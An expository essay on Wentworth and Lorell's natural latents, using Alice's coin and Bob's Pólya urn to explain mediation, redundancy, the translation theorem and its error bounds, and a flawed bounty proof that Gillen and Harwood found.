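# Whether agents with different priors over the same observables recover equivalent natural latents

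## Two agents, the same observations and different models

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that accounts for everything two or more observed things have in common and can be worked out from any one of them alone. A standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, and measuring any one region reveals it to good precision. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region carry almost no further information about the molecules in another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that if two agents make the same predictions and each explains them with a natural latent, each agent's latent can be computed from the other's. The result bears on whether concepts depend on the particular mind that holds them. If temperature were a quirk of one physicist's thinking,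 we would have little reason to expect a second physicist, or an AI system trained on the same measurements, to have a corresponding concept.

The theorem requires the two agents' predictions to match exactly. Agents with different priors will often violate this requirement, and they can do so in quite different ways.

### Alice, Bob and the coin machine

Suppose a closed machine prints the results of 1,000 coin flips, pauses, and then prints 1,000 more. Wentworth and Lorell use the same two batches in a worked example. The first batch, X1, and the second, X2, are the observables, the variables that both agents can see. The agents, Alice and Bob, are Bayesians, which means that each assigns probabilities to what might happen and revises them by the rules of probability as results come in.

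Alice thinks the machine contains a coin with some fixed bias p, the chance that a flip lands heads. She cannot see p but uses it to explain the flips she sees, which makes it a latent. Her prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before the first flip, when she considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Alice predicts the flips by averaging over the possible values of p. Her probability for two heads in a row is the integral of p² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. Someone certain that the coin is fair would give 1/4. Alice's figure is higher because a first head makes her suspect that the coin favours heads. For any sequence of n flips containing k heads, the same averaging gives k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. These probabilities, with the latent averaged out, form her predictive distribution, which is the only part of her model that watching the flips can test. *Why Care About Natural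 Latents?* makes the point in terms of betting, noting that two agents with the same predictive distribution will give the same odds on any bet about what they observe, even if their models differ internally.

### Information in bits

Comparing two models requires measuring how much one variable reveals about another and how far apart two sets of predictions are. Information theory provides measures of both, in bits.

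The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, calculated as the sum of −P(x) log₂ P(x) over the possible values x. A fair flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits. For Alice, who does not know the bias, a batch of 1,000 flips has an entropy of about 726 bits.

Mutual information, H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives the example of a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, which share 0.531 bits. Under Alice's model, two single flips share only 0.082 bits, and her two batches share a little under 4 bits. Almost all of the 726 bits in the first batch therefore have no bearing on the second, because they concern the order in which heads and tails fell. A latent that explains the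 connection between the batches has to account for the bits they share.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when, for an agent who knows the third, learning one of them reveals nothing more about the other. If Alice learns that p is 0.7, she gives two heads a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the mutual information between the two flips drops from 0.082 bits to 0. The theorem requires this independence only within each agent's own model. One commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* had wrongly supposed that the observables must be independent in the world itself, in some frequentist sense.

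The last quantity, the KL divergence of P from Q, compares two distributions over the same variable. It is written D(P‖Q) and equals the sum of P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)] over all x. This is the expected evidence against Q and in favour of P, in bits, from one draw from P. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, each flip supplies an average of 0.189 bits against the hypothesis that it is fair. Fifty flips supply about 9.4 bits, or odds of roughly 700 to 1. The divergence is not symmetric. If the coin is fair, each flip supplies an average of 0.208 bits against the 75% hypothesis. A divergence of zero means that the two distributions are identical, so no amount of data will favour either.

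### Quine's problem

Bob thinks the machine holds an urn instead of a coin. The urn starts with one blue ball and one red. The machine draws a ball at random, prints "heads" for blue or "tails" for red, and returns the ball along with another of the same colour. Probabilists call this Pólya's urn. After a first head, the urn holds two blue balls and one red, so the probability of a second head is 2/3. The probability of two heads in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as it was for Alice.

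Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. After n draws of which k were blue, Bob's probability that the next is blue is (k+1)/(n+2), and Alice gets the same fraction by averaging over p. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, Bob multiplies 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and gets 1/12, while Alice integrates p²(1−p) and also gets 1/12. *Polya's Urn* proves in general that the two processes produce the same distribution over sequences. The KL divergence between Alice's predictions and Bob's is therefore zero.

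Yet they disagree about nearly everything inside the machine. Alice believes in a bias that is fixed from the start, and that past flips have no influence on future ones. Bob believes in no such constant. Alice would attribute an early run of heads to the bias, while Bob would consider it a cause of later heads. Their latents also differ in kind. Alice's is p, which can be any number between 0 and 1. In Bob's model, the two batches are connected by the content of the urn at the pause, when it holds 1,002 balls, of which anywhere from 1 to 1,001 are blue. More flips would not help a third observer, who began by giving each story a probability of one half, decide between them. Both stories assign the same probability to every possible sequence, so the observer's probabilities would stay at one half.

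Wentworth and Lorell trace this difficulty to the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), Quine considered the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that agrees with it on all observations, contradicts it logically, and is more than the same theory in different words. To illustrate what the last condition rules out, he swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one, since it affirms things of "electrons" that the old text denied, but the difference is only terminological. Quine asked whether there must be rivals that no such reinterpretation, "however devious", could reconcile, and called this an open question.

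Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proves that a theory has a rival of the kind Quine described if it is consistent, has axioms a computer could list, and posits infinitely many theoretical entities. A straightforward formalisation of general relativity would qualify, because it posits infinitely many real numbers. The rivals in the proof are contrived, however. Johannesson builds them by renaming the theoretical terms and adding new "numbers", together with a claim about them that amounts to saying the enlarged theory is consistent.

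Philosophers of science have often found manufactured rivals unpersuasive. The best-known natural example is Bas van Fraassen's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. The obvious reply is to drop the claim about absolute motion, since the physics does not need it. That reply is harder to make against the coin and the urn, because an agent that posits neither and keeps only the formula (k+1)/(n+2) has no account of why the flips are connected.

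Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin raised a different objection. What counts as observable changes as instruments improve, so two theories that agree about everything observable today may disagree about what can be observed tomorrow. This is plainly true of the machine, since anyone who opens it will find a coin, an urn, or something else. The objection matters less for the question about latents, though, because Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X1 and X2. Alice and Bob can still disagree about what they would see inside the machine.

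Quine's distinction between real and terminological differences applies fairly directly to the machine. Suppose a third agent, Carol, keeps track of q, the chance of tails, where Alice keeps track of p. Carol and Alice have the same theory, since q is just 1 − p and either number yields the other. They differ only in terminology, like the two physicists who swapped their words. The same is true of Alice and Bob if each one's latent can be computed from the other's to within whatever error one is prepared to accept. Asking whether two agents have equivalent latents is therefore a probabilistic version of asking whether two theories differ in more than vocabulary.

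Radical mismatch seems to be uncommon in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already picked out roughly the right candidate meanings. They also cite evidence that separately trained neural networks arrive at similar internal representations. These observations suggest that convergence is the normal outcome, but they do not explain it or establish its limits.

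### Four ways for priors to differ

Two agents can have "different priors" in at least four senses, and whether their latents are equivalent depends on which sense applies.

(a) The agents make the same predictions but use different latents. This is the case of the coin and the urn, and the only case the exact theorem covers. The agents' priors assign probabilities to different hidden things, but averaging over those hidden things gives both agents the same distribution over the observables, so no experiment on the observables could tell the agents apart.

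(b) The predictions differ slightly. Suppose Bob's urn starts with two blue balls and two red. He now gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 3/5 = 0.30, against Alice's 0.33. If the flips come from Alice's distribution, the expected evidence against Bob's never exceeds about 0.3 bits, however many flips the machine prints. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* notes that agents who differ in this way could in principle settle the matter by experiment, because they make different predictions. Here, a single machine could never settle it, and gathering 10 bits of evidence would take more than thirty machines. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* tests the assumption that a small difference in predictions can make only a small difference to the latents.

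(c) The starting predictions differ widely and the data are shared. Bob's urn begins with 99 blue balls and one red, so before the first flip he gives heads a probability of 0.99, while Alice gives it 0.5. Both then watch 1,000 flips, and 300 land heads. Alice's probability that the next flip is heads is now 0.300 and Bob's is 0.363. After 100,000 flips with the same proportion of heads, their probabilities differ by less than 0.001. Shared data bring the predictions together in this example, but it doesn't show whether they also bring the latents together, or whether they would for agents whose models have less in common than two urns or two coins. Shared data is also a strong assumption. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that two agents almost never see the same data, and that the more interesting case is one where each has its own spreadsheet and they have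 only a third in common.

(d) The priors over programs differ. Alice and Bob have so far considered only coins and urns. If a machine printed heads and tails in strict alternation for 1,000 flips, Alice would have given that sequence a probability of about 2^−1005, the same as any other sequence with 500 heads, and would still expect a coin. A Solomonoff inductor, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the method in the 1960s, instead spreads its initial probability over every computer program that might be producing the data, with a weight of about 2^−L for a program L bits long. It notices the alternation quickly because a very short program prints it. Such a prior is called universal, but there is more than one, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the universal machine chosen to run it. If Alice and Bob both use universal priors, and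 the alternating program takes 100 bits in her language and 130 in his, she initially gives it about a billion times the weight he does. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* poses the problem of shared concepts for such agents through a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and a bartender who has to work out which other drinks would count as "one of those". The latent in that setting is a string of code rather than a random variable like p, and it is the part of a shortest description that several pieces of data have in common.

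## When predictions agree exactly: the translation theorem

Alice's coin and Bob's urn give identical predictions, so only conditions on the latents themselves can guarantee that the latents correspond. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation sets a lower limit on how much information a latent contains, redundancy sets an upper limit, and the theorem combines these limits.

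### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if the two observables are independent given Λ:

P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) × P(x2 | λ), for all values x1, x2 and λ.

Λ must then already contain all the information X1 gives about X2. The standard example is a die of unknown bias. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones, so the bias is a mediator. Mediation sets a minimum on what a latent contains but no maximum. If we attach the result of an unrelated coin toss to the bias, the pair still mediates. So does the complete record of X1, since someone who has it learns nothing more from X1.

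The redundancy condition sets an upper limit on the information a latent can contain. A latent Λ is a redund over X1 and X2 if there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, so either observable alone determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bicycle cut into small patches. The bicycle's colour is a redund to the extent that you can tell it from any one patch.

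Neither condition implies the other. The bicycle's colour is probably a poor mediator, because neighbouring patches may also share the lighting, or a tube that runs through both, and the colour gives no information about those. The bias of the die is not a redund over single rolls, because one roll gives very little information about it.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly does, because each of several distant regions is nearly enough to determine it, and the regions are nearly independent of one another given the temperature.

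### Why a mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that, for any mediator M and any redund R over the same observables, R is a function of M.

Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as the only channel through which information can pass between X1 and X2. Since R is present in full at both ends, it must have gone through the channel. The exact proof is short:

1. Fix a value m of the mediator. Given m, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too.
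2. Pick any possible value v of the redund, and let r be the probability that R = v given m. By independence, the probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal v is r × r.
3. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are the same variable, R. The probability that both equal v is therefore just r.
4. So r = r², which leaves only r = 0 or r = 1. Given m, every value of R is either certain or impossible, and m therefore settles R.

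The argument compares two independent readings of the same quantity. If independent readings always agree, the quantity has no remaining uncertainty. The argument therefore needs two observables, and two are enough even when there are many more.

The proof doesn't require M and R to come from the same agent, or either agent to know what the other's latent is. M can also be far more detailed than R. In the gas, M might be the position and velocity of every molecule in one region, and R might be whether the temperature is above 50°C, an example from Wentworth and Lorell's earlier presentation of the mathematics.

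### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent Λ is both a mediator and a redund, so it can take either role in the theorem. Because Λ is a redund, every other mediator determines it, so no mediator can contain less information than Λ. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every other redund, so no redund can contain more.

Temperature illustrates both halves. The full state of one region is a mediator, and so is the temperature combined with the roll of an unrelated die. We can recover the temperature from either. Whether the gas is above 50°C and whether it is above 100°C are both redunds, and the temperature determines both. A latent that omitted some of the information in the temperature would not mediate. If it included the speed of a particular molecule, it would not be redundant, because we can't learn that speed from a distant region.

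If Λ and Λ′ are both natural over the same observables, each is both a mediator and a redund, so each determines the other. Natural latents are unique in the sense that they contain the same information, though they may differ in notation, as Carol's q differs from Alice's p.

Uniqueness does not require a single latent to satisfy both conditions. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as a mediator that every other mediator determines. Any two minimal mediators therefore determine each other, because each is also a mediator. The same holds for maximal redunds. When a natural latent exists, the minimal mediator and the maximal redund also coincide. This is not guaranteed in general, since a maximal redund sometimes exists where no natural latent does.

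### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Alice has a latent A and Bob has a latent B, and Alice wants to know that A is a function of B without inspecting Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents have the same predictive distribution over X1 and X2, that they divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way, and that each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2 in that agent's own model. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B, for every latent B that Bob might use, if and only if A is natural.

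The "if" half follows at once. A natural latent is a redund, Bob's latent is a mediator, and a mediator determines every redund.

The "only if" half uses the fact that the complete record of X1 is itself a mediator, so Bob can choose B = X1. If Alice's guarantee covers every latent open to Bob, it covers this one, so A must be a function of X1. Bob can also choose B = X2, so A must be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

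The phrase "for every latent B that Bob might use" is essential to this half. A successful translation between two particular agents shows very little. Alice can compute p from Carol's q whatever the observables are, even if they are two single flips, over which p is far from redundant. That translation succeeds because Carol's latent happens to suit Alice. Guaranteeing a translation before anyone knows who the other agent will be requires naturality.

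The necessity proof relies on a Bob who uses raw data as his latent, which may seem unrealistic. If we knew that Bob's latents came from some narrower class, a weaker condition on Alice's might be enough, and Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints". But a Bob with an ordinary causal story can also have a latent that summarizes X1. The content of his urn at the pause, for example, is just the number of heads in the first batch plus one.

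We have to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because the guarantee alone doesn't imply it. Suppose her latent is a constant, say the number 7. Bob can compute it from anything, so it translates into any model he could have. It is also trivially a redund, even though it carries no information. But it doesn't explain why the flips are connected, and it mediates only if X1 and X2 were already independent.

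The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If A is natural and B only mediates, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but Bob's may contain much that Alice's does not. For example, if B = X1, Bob's latent includes the exact order of a thousand flips. For the two latents to be equivalent, B must be natural too.

A one-way guarantee is still useful. Wentworth and Lorell apply it to scientific theories, with a physicist of the past as Alice and a later physicist as Bob. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory must be a function of the new theory's latents. The old physicist could check this without knowing what the new theory will look like. The guarantee depends on these assumptions, so it doesn't cover a new theory that predicts something different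 about those two parts.

### How the data are divided

The theorem depends on the assumption that both agents split the data in the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob grouped the 2,000 flips into odd-numbered and even-numbered flips instead of first and second batches. Alice's bias would still mediate between the two groups, but the content of Bob's urn at the pause would not. It fixes the number of heads in the first batch, so a surplus of heads among that batch's odd flips would imply a shortage among its even ones. Bob would need a different latent for the theorem to apply to him.

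Which latents count as natural also depends on how finely we divide the data. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives an earlier version of the necessity argument for a spreadsheet with n columns. The columns are independent given all but one of them, so the second agent may use "everything except column i" as a latent, for any i. The first agent's latent must therefore be recoverable from any n − 1 columns. With two columns, this means recovering it from each column alone, but with a thousand the requirement is much weaker. For example, any 999 of 1,000 die rolls give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, while a single roll gives almost no information about it.

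The error bounds that Wentworth and Lorell prove for the weaker condition grow with the number of observables. They therefore recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500, each large enough to give a decent estimate on its own. Many different groupings give about the same latent, but the agents do need to agree on one.

### Where agreement on observables enters

The proof treats A and B as variables in a single distribution, but neither agent's model contains both latents. Alice's model gives a joint distribution over X1, X2 and A, and Bob's gives one over X1, X2 and B. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* acknowledges that some readers may find a distribution over both latents "philosophically suspect", and suggests an alternative that uses program lengths instead of entropies.

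Two agents' latents are much easier to compare when the agents have the same distribution over the observables X, because one joint distribution can then match both models. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier presentation defines a latent by a rule for sampling it from the observables, P(Λ | X). We can therefore draw X from the shared distribution, then draw Alice's latent A by her rule and Bob's latent B by his. The result matches Alice's model over X and A, and Bob's over X and B. If the agents had different distributions over X, no joint distribution could match both.

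For exact redunds we need even less. If A = f1(X1), Bob can compute A in his own model, taking only f1 from Alice's. The proof then requires f1(X1) and f2(X2) to be equal in Bob's model, as they are in Alice's. They will be, as long as Bob gives zero probability to every pair of observations to which Alice gives zero. Even if the agents disagree widely about how likely the remaining pairs are, A is still a function of B in Bob's model.

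This tolerance is fragile because it depends on probabilities of exactly zero. If Alice considers a mismatch between f1(X1) and f2(X2) very unlikely but not impossible, Bob may consider it somewhat more likely, and small differences between their predictions can then make the translation fail.

### When an exact natural latent exists

If Λ is an exact redund, then f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. This is a deterministic constraint between the observables, in which some feature of X1 always matches some feature of X2. If Λ also mediates, the observables are independent given the value of that feature. Conversely, a feature of this kind satisfies both conditions by construction. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

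Two printers are wired to one hidden switch. When the switch is up, each prints a random letter, and when it is down, each prints a random digit. The two characters are always of the same kind, but beyond that, knowing one gives no information about the other. "Letter or digit" is therefore an exact natural latent. In a table of the joint probabilities, with the first printer's characters as rows and the second's as columns, the non-zero entries form two separate blocks, and the latent identifies the block.

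Wentworth and Lorell describe a physical version of the same pattern, in systems that preserve one part of their state while scrambling the rest. If you put a marble in one of two deep bowls on a tray and shake the tray for a minute, the marble will almost certainly stay in its bowl, but its final position within the bowl will be nearly independent of its starting position. The bowl it occupies is an approximate natural latent over its starting and final positions.

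The coin machine has no such blocks. For two single flips, Alice gives a positive probability to all four results (heads-heads, heads-tails and so on), so an exact redund would need f1(heads) = f2(heads) = f1(tails) = f2(tails), which makes it a constant. A constant explains none of the 0.082 bits that the flips share, so there is no exact natural latent.

Longer batches don't help. Alice gives a positive probability to every sequence of 2,000 flips, so the only exact redund over her two batches is again a constant. The exact theorem holds for Alice and Bob's machine, but we learn nothing about the machine from it. The same is true for any pair of connected observables where every combination of values has positive probability, which must include nearly everything anyone measures. Wentworth and Lorell also note that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

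### The theorem with errors

To extend the theorem, we need to measure how far a latent falls short of each condition. The mediation error is I(X1; X2 | M), the number of bits that the observables still share given the latent. The redundancy error for each observable is H(R | Xj), the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing that observable. (This measure penalises stochastic latents, which contain randomness of their own. Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved that a good stochastic natural latent always has a reasonably good deterministic counterpart.)

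The theorem then becomes an inequality:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

The uncertainty about the redund R, given the mediator M, is at most the sum of the three errors. If all three are zero, M determines R, as in the exact case.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. An arrow diagram such as X1 ← M → X2 means that X1 and X2 are independent given M, and its error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one the diagram describes. Their main tool is the "Dangly Bit Lemma". If a diagram that includes X holds to within ε′ bits, and X determines Y to within ε bits, then we can attach a copy of Y to X and the enlarged diagram holds to within ε + ε′ bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the proof as two applications of this lemma. We start with X1 ← M → X2, attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2, and then delete X1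 and X2. This leaves R ← M → R, which means that two copies of R are independent given M. The error of this diagram is H(R | M).

The following derivation reaches the same inequality using only entropies, the approach taken in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*.

1. Split the uncertainty about R given M into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain: H(R | M) = I(R; X1 | M) + H(R | X1, M).
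2. The part that remains is at most H(R | X1), since knowing M as well can only reduce it.
3. The part that X1 would remove is at most what X1 reveals about R and X2 together. This equals I(X1; X2 | M) + I(R; X1 | X2, M).
4. The last term is at most H(R | X2), because X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about R than X2 has left.

Adding the errors gives the bound. Two of the errors involve only the redund and one involves only the mediator, so Alice and Bob can each compute their share of the bound from their own model.

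The approximate version of the theorem has the same form. If Alice's latent is a redund to within ε_red bits for each observable, and Bob's mediates to within ε_med bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If both latents are approximately natural, a bound of this kind holds in each direction.

### The majority result of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out the numbers for two batches of 1,000 flips with a uniform prior on the bias, which is Alice's model of the machine. The redund is the median of the first batch, which for coin flips is the majority result. Their calculation counts a 500–500 split as heads. The mediator is the bias p, which has zero mediation error.

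The first batch determines its own median exactly, so H(R | X1) = 0. The second batch does so only approximately. If Alice knows only that the second batch had N2 heads, her probability that the first had N1 is

P(N1 | N2) = [(n+1)! / (N2! (n−N2)!)] × [n! / (N1! (n−N1)!)] × [(N1+N2)! (2n−N1−N2)! / (2n+1)!],

where n = 1,000. Adding this up over every N1 from 500 to 1,000 gives her probability that the first median was heads. If the second batch had 520 heads, the probability is about 82%, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. If it had 600 heads, she is all but certain. Every value of N2 from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely under her prior, and averaging over them gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

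A rough estimate gives much the same answer. The second batch is a poor guide to the median only if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the uncertain range runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. That range holds 6% of the prior, and the median has close to one bit of uncertainty there, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the standard bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This is looser than necessary because it counts the larger of the two redundancy errors twice. Counting each error once gives 0 + 0 + 0.058, so the bias determines the median to within 0.058 bits. The true figure is lower, around 0.041 bits, because the exact bias is more informative than an estimate of it from 1,000 flips.

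These uncertainties are small compared with the initial 1 bit. For a yes-or-no latent, an uncertainty of ε bits means the best guess is wrong at most a fraction ε/2 of the time, so a bound of 0.058 bits limits errors to at most 3% of cases. The medians of the two batches disagree a little under 2% of the time.

A second possible mediator is the content of Bob's urn at the pause, which records how many heads came up in the first batch and so determines the first median without error. Bob has to predict the second median from the first batch, and his uncertainty is 0.058 bits, the same as Alice's when she works backwards from the second batch to the first. Bob's latent therefore exactly meets the bound for the second median, which is also 0.058 bits, so the three-error inequality cannot be improved in general.

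The table shows how various latents perform on the two batches, with all figures in bits. The second column gives the mediation error, and the third gives the redundancy error for whichever batch gives less information about the latent.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| Median of the first batch | 2.9 | 0.058 |
| Content of Bob's urn at the pause | 0 | 6.1 |
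| Full record of the first batch | 0 | 722 |
| Total heads in both batches | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Alice's bias p, to unlimited precision | 0 | infinite |

None of these is a good natural latent. The median is easy to determine from either batch, but it accounts for only about one of the 3.9 bits that the batches share. The bias and the urn account for all 3.9 bits but contain detail that cannot be determined from the other batch.

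The total number of heads surprisingly fails as a natural latent, although it looks like the best available estimate of the bias. Anyone who knows the total can subtract the heads in one batch to get the exact number in the other, so the batches share more information given the total than they did without it. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier presentation warns about the same mistake with the average frequencies of a die, and says the most subtle errors in using natural latents tend to involve it. The last few digits of the average carry a lot of information about individual rolls, whereas a bias stated with suitable uncertainty does not.

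A better candidate is the bias rounded to a sensible number of digits. Coarser rounding makes this value easier to determine from either batch, but the value then explains less of what the batches share. Changing the rounding to reduce one error therefore increases the other, which limits how small both can be at once.

For Alice and Bob, the theorem guarantees agreement about the coarse features of their latents. One such feature is whether the machine favours heads, which each agent could recover from the other's latent with little error. The guarantee does not extend to the full latents. Even someone who knew Alice's p exactly would have about 5.6 bits of uncertainty about the number of blue balls in Bob's urn.

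## What counts as the same latent

Alice's p leaves 5.6 bits of uncertainty about Bob's urn. Whether this counts as a failure of translation depends on what we require of equivalent latents, and there are at least three possible standards.

### Three standards of equivalence

Under the strictest standard, two latents are the same if each is a function of the other. Alice's p and Carol's q meet this standard because q = 1 − p.

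The approximate theorem uses a looser standard, which requires each latent to have low entropy given the other, so that H(A | B) and H(B | A) are both at most some small ε. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this implies that some function of B usually gives the right value of A. It does for latents with finitely many values, since the most likely value of A given B is then wrong with probability at most ε/2. But a function of B can usually give the right value of A even when the entropy is high. If A matches B 99% of the time and is otherwise a random string of 1,000 bits, the entropy of A given B is about 10 bits, because each mismatch takes about 1,000 bits to describe.

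The loosest standard counts two latents, A and B, as the same if learning one doesn't change any prediction about the observables for someone who already knows the other. In symbols, I(A; X | B) and I(B; X | A) are both zero or nearly zero, where X is X1 and X2 together.

Latents that include private noise can meet the loosest standard but fail the other two. In the example of two printers wired to a hidden switch, suppose Alice's latent is the switch's position together with 20 tosses of an imaginary coin, and Bob's is the switch's position with 20 imaginary tosses of his own. Both latents give identical predictions about the printed characters, so they meet the loosest standard perfectly. But each leaves 20 bits of uncertainty about the other, and neither is a function of the other. Few people would call this a real difference in concepts, since the tosses have nothing to do with the printers.

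In the coin machine example, the choice of standard matters only when going from Bob to Alice. Given Bob's count of blue balls, the entropy of p is infinite, because p has endlessly many digits. But most of those digits make no practical difference to the flips, and p adds only about 0.5 bits of information about the two batches to what Bob's count already gives. Going from Alice to Bob, both standards give 5.6 bits, because everything p leaves uncertain about Bob's count is information about the first batch of flips.

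### Deterministic and stochastic latents

The observables fix a deterministic latent, such as the majority result of the first batch. A stochastic latent also has randomness of its own. Alice's p is stochastic, since even 2,000 flips only narrow it to within about 0.01.

There are two corresponding ways to measure redundancy. The deterministic version is the one used so far, the conditional entropy H(Λ | X2). The stochastic version is the conditional mutual information I(Λ; X1 | X2), which counts only the part of that uncertainty that X1 could remove. The two are related by

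H(Λ | X2) = I(Λ; X1 | X2) + H(Λ | X1, X2).

The last term is the latent's own randomness. It is zero for a deterministic latent, and the two measures then agree.

The redundancy error of the bias p is infinite by the first measure but only about 0.5 bits by the second, because doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate of p by a factor of √2, which adds about half a bit of information about p. The mediation error is zero, so the three errors total about 1 bit, compared with the 3.9 bits that the batches share. The bias is therefore a fairly good stochastic natural latent, but it fails as a deterministic one.

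A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave a more everyday example, in which the temperature affects whether your bathroom mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about your skin from the mirror. If you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The deterministic counterpart would be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. The commenter noted that this works only if fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

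### Latents related only through the data

The translation theorem has a stochastic version. If M is a mediator and R is a redund in the stochastic sense, then

I(R; X | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + I(R; X1 | X2) + I(R; X2 | X1).

This bound has the same form as the one for deterministic latents, but its conclusion is weaker. It limits how much R could add to M's predictions about the data, without limiting the uncertainty about R itself.

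It also needs the assumption that M and R are independent given the data. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits. Alice's latent is a fair coin toss T, independent of both bits, and Bob's latent records whether T matches X1. Bob's latent on its own is also independent of the data, so all three errors on the right-hand side are zero. But the two latents together determine X1, so Alice's latent adds a full bit of information about the data to Bob's. This is possible only because Bob's latent still depends on Alice's toss once the data are given.

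Wentworth and Lorell note that we can typically satisfy the assumption by construction. If each agent has a rule for drawing a latent from the data, we draw the two latents separately. A deterministic redund satisfies the assumption automatically, because the data determine it completely and leave no randomness that could correlate with another latent. An earlier paper of theirs used stochastic latents. They later called it "mediocre", mainly because the guarantees were less satisfying and everything came with an "ugly and confusing caveat".

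### Resampling

Deterministic latents give cleaner guarantees, but people commonly use stochastic ones, such as p and temperature. It would help to know that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. Wentworth and Lorell's main tool for showing this was resampling.

To resample p from the second batch, Alice computes her probabilities for p from that batch alone and draws a new value p′ from them. Since p′ depends on the first batch only through the second, I(p′; X1 | X2) is exactly zero, which satisfies one of the two redundancy conditions. The other should hold approximately if both batches give nearly the same information about p, because p′ should then have much the same relation to the first batch as p did.

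For the coin machine, this is about right. The redundancy errors change from 0.5 and 0.5 bits to 0 and 0.79, and the mediation error rises from 0 to 0.29. The total goes from 1 bit to about 1.1. (Resampling also provides a way to compare latents under two different distributions, which becomes useful when the agents' predictions differ.)

### The bounty and the withdrawn proof

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize in *$500 Bounty Problem* for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. In August they published their own two-stage proof and closed the bounty.

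The first stage was a theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). If a latent's two redundancy errors are each at most ε, resampling makes one error zero and supposedly keeps the other at most 9ε.

The second stage improves the resampled latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if one redundancy condition holds exactly at that point, any two latent values that could both occur with the same data make identical predictions about one of the observables, so we can merge them without increasing any error. Once we have merged all such values, the data determine the latent. In the bathroom example, we would draw a temperature based on the state of the mirror, improve that latent, and merge temperatures until only "fog" and "no fog" remained.

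Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty themselves, but instead worked through the published proof, hoping to improve the bound. After about twenty hours, they found a mistake in the first stage. That stage shrinks all the errors in proportion by replacing the latent with an uninformative constant most of the time. It then treats the KL divergence between very close distributions as the square of an ordinary distance, so three steps of length √ε cover at most 3√ε, which gives a divergence of at most 9ε. But KL divergence behaves like a squared distance only if the probabilities being compared have a ratio close to 1. Shrinking 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.0001 and 0.0004 makes their difference tiny but leaves their ratio at 4.

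Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, in which the remaining error was more than 10 times the larger of the original two. Wentworth and Lorell adjusted its parameters, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and found that the ratio grows without limit, so the theorem would also fail with any constant larger than 9. Both pairs had seen such violations in earlier numerical searches and attributed them to rounding.

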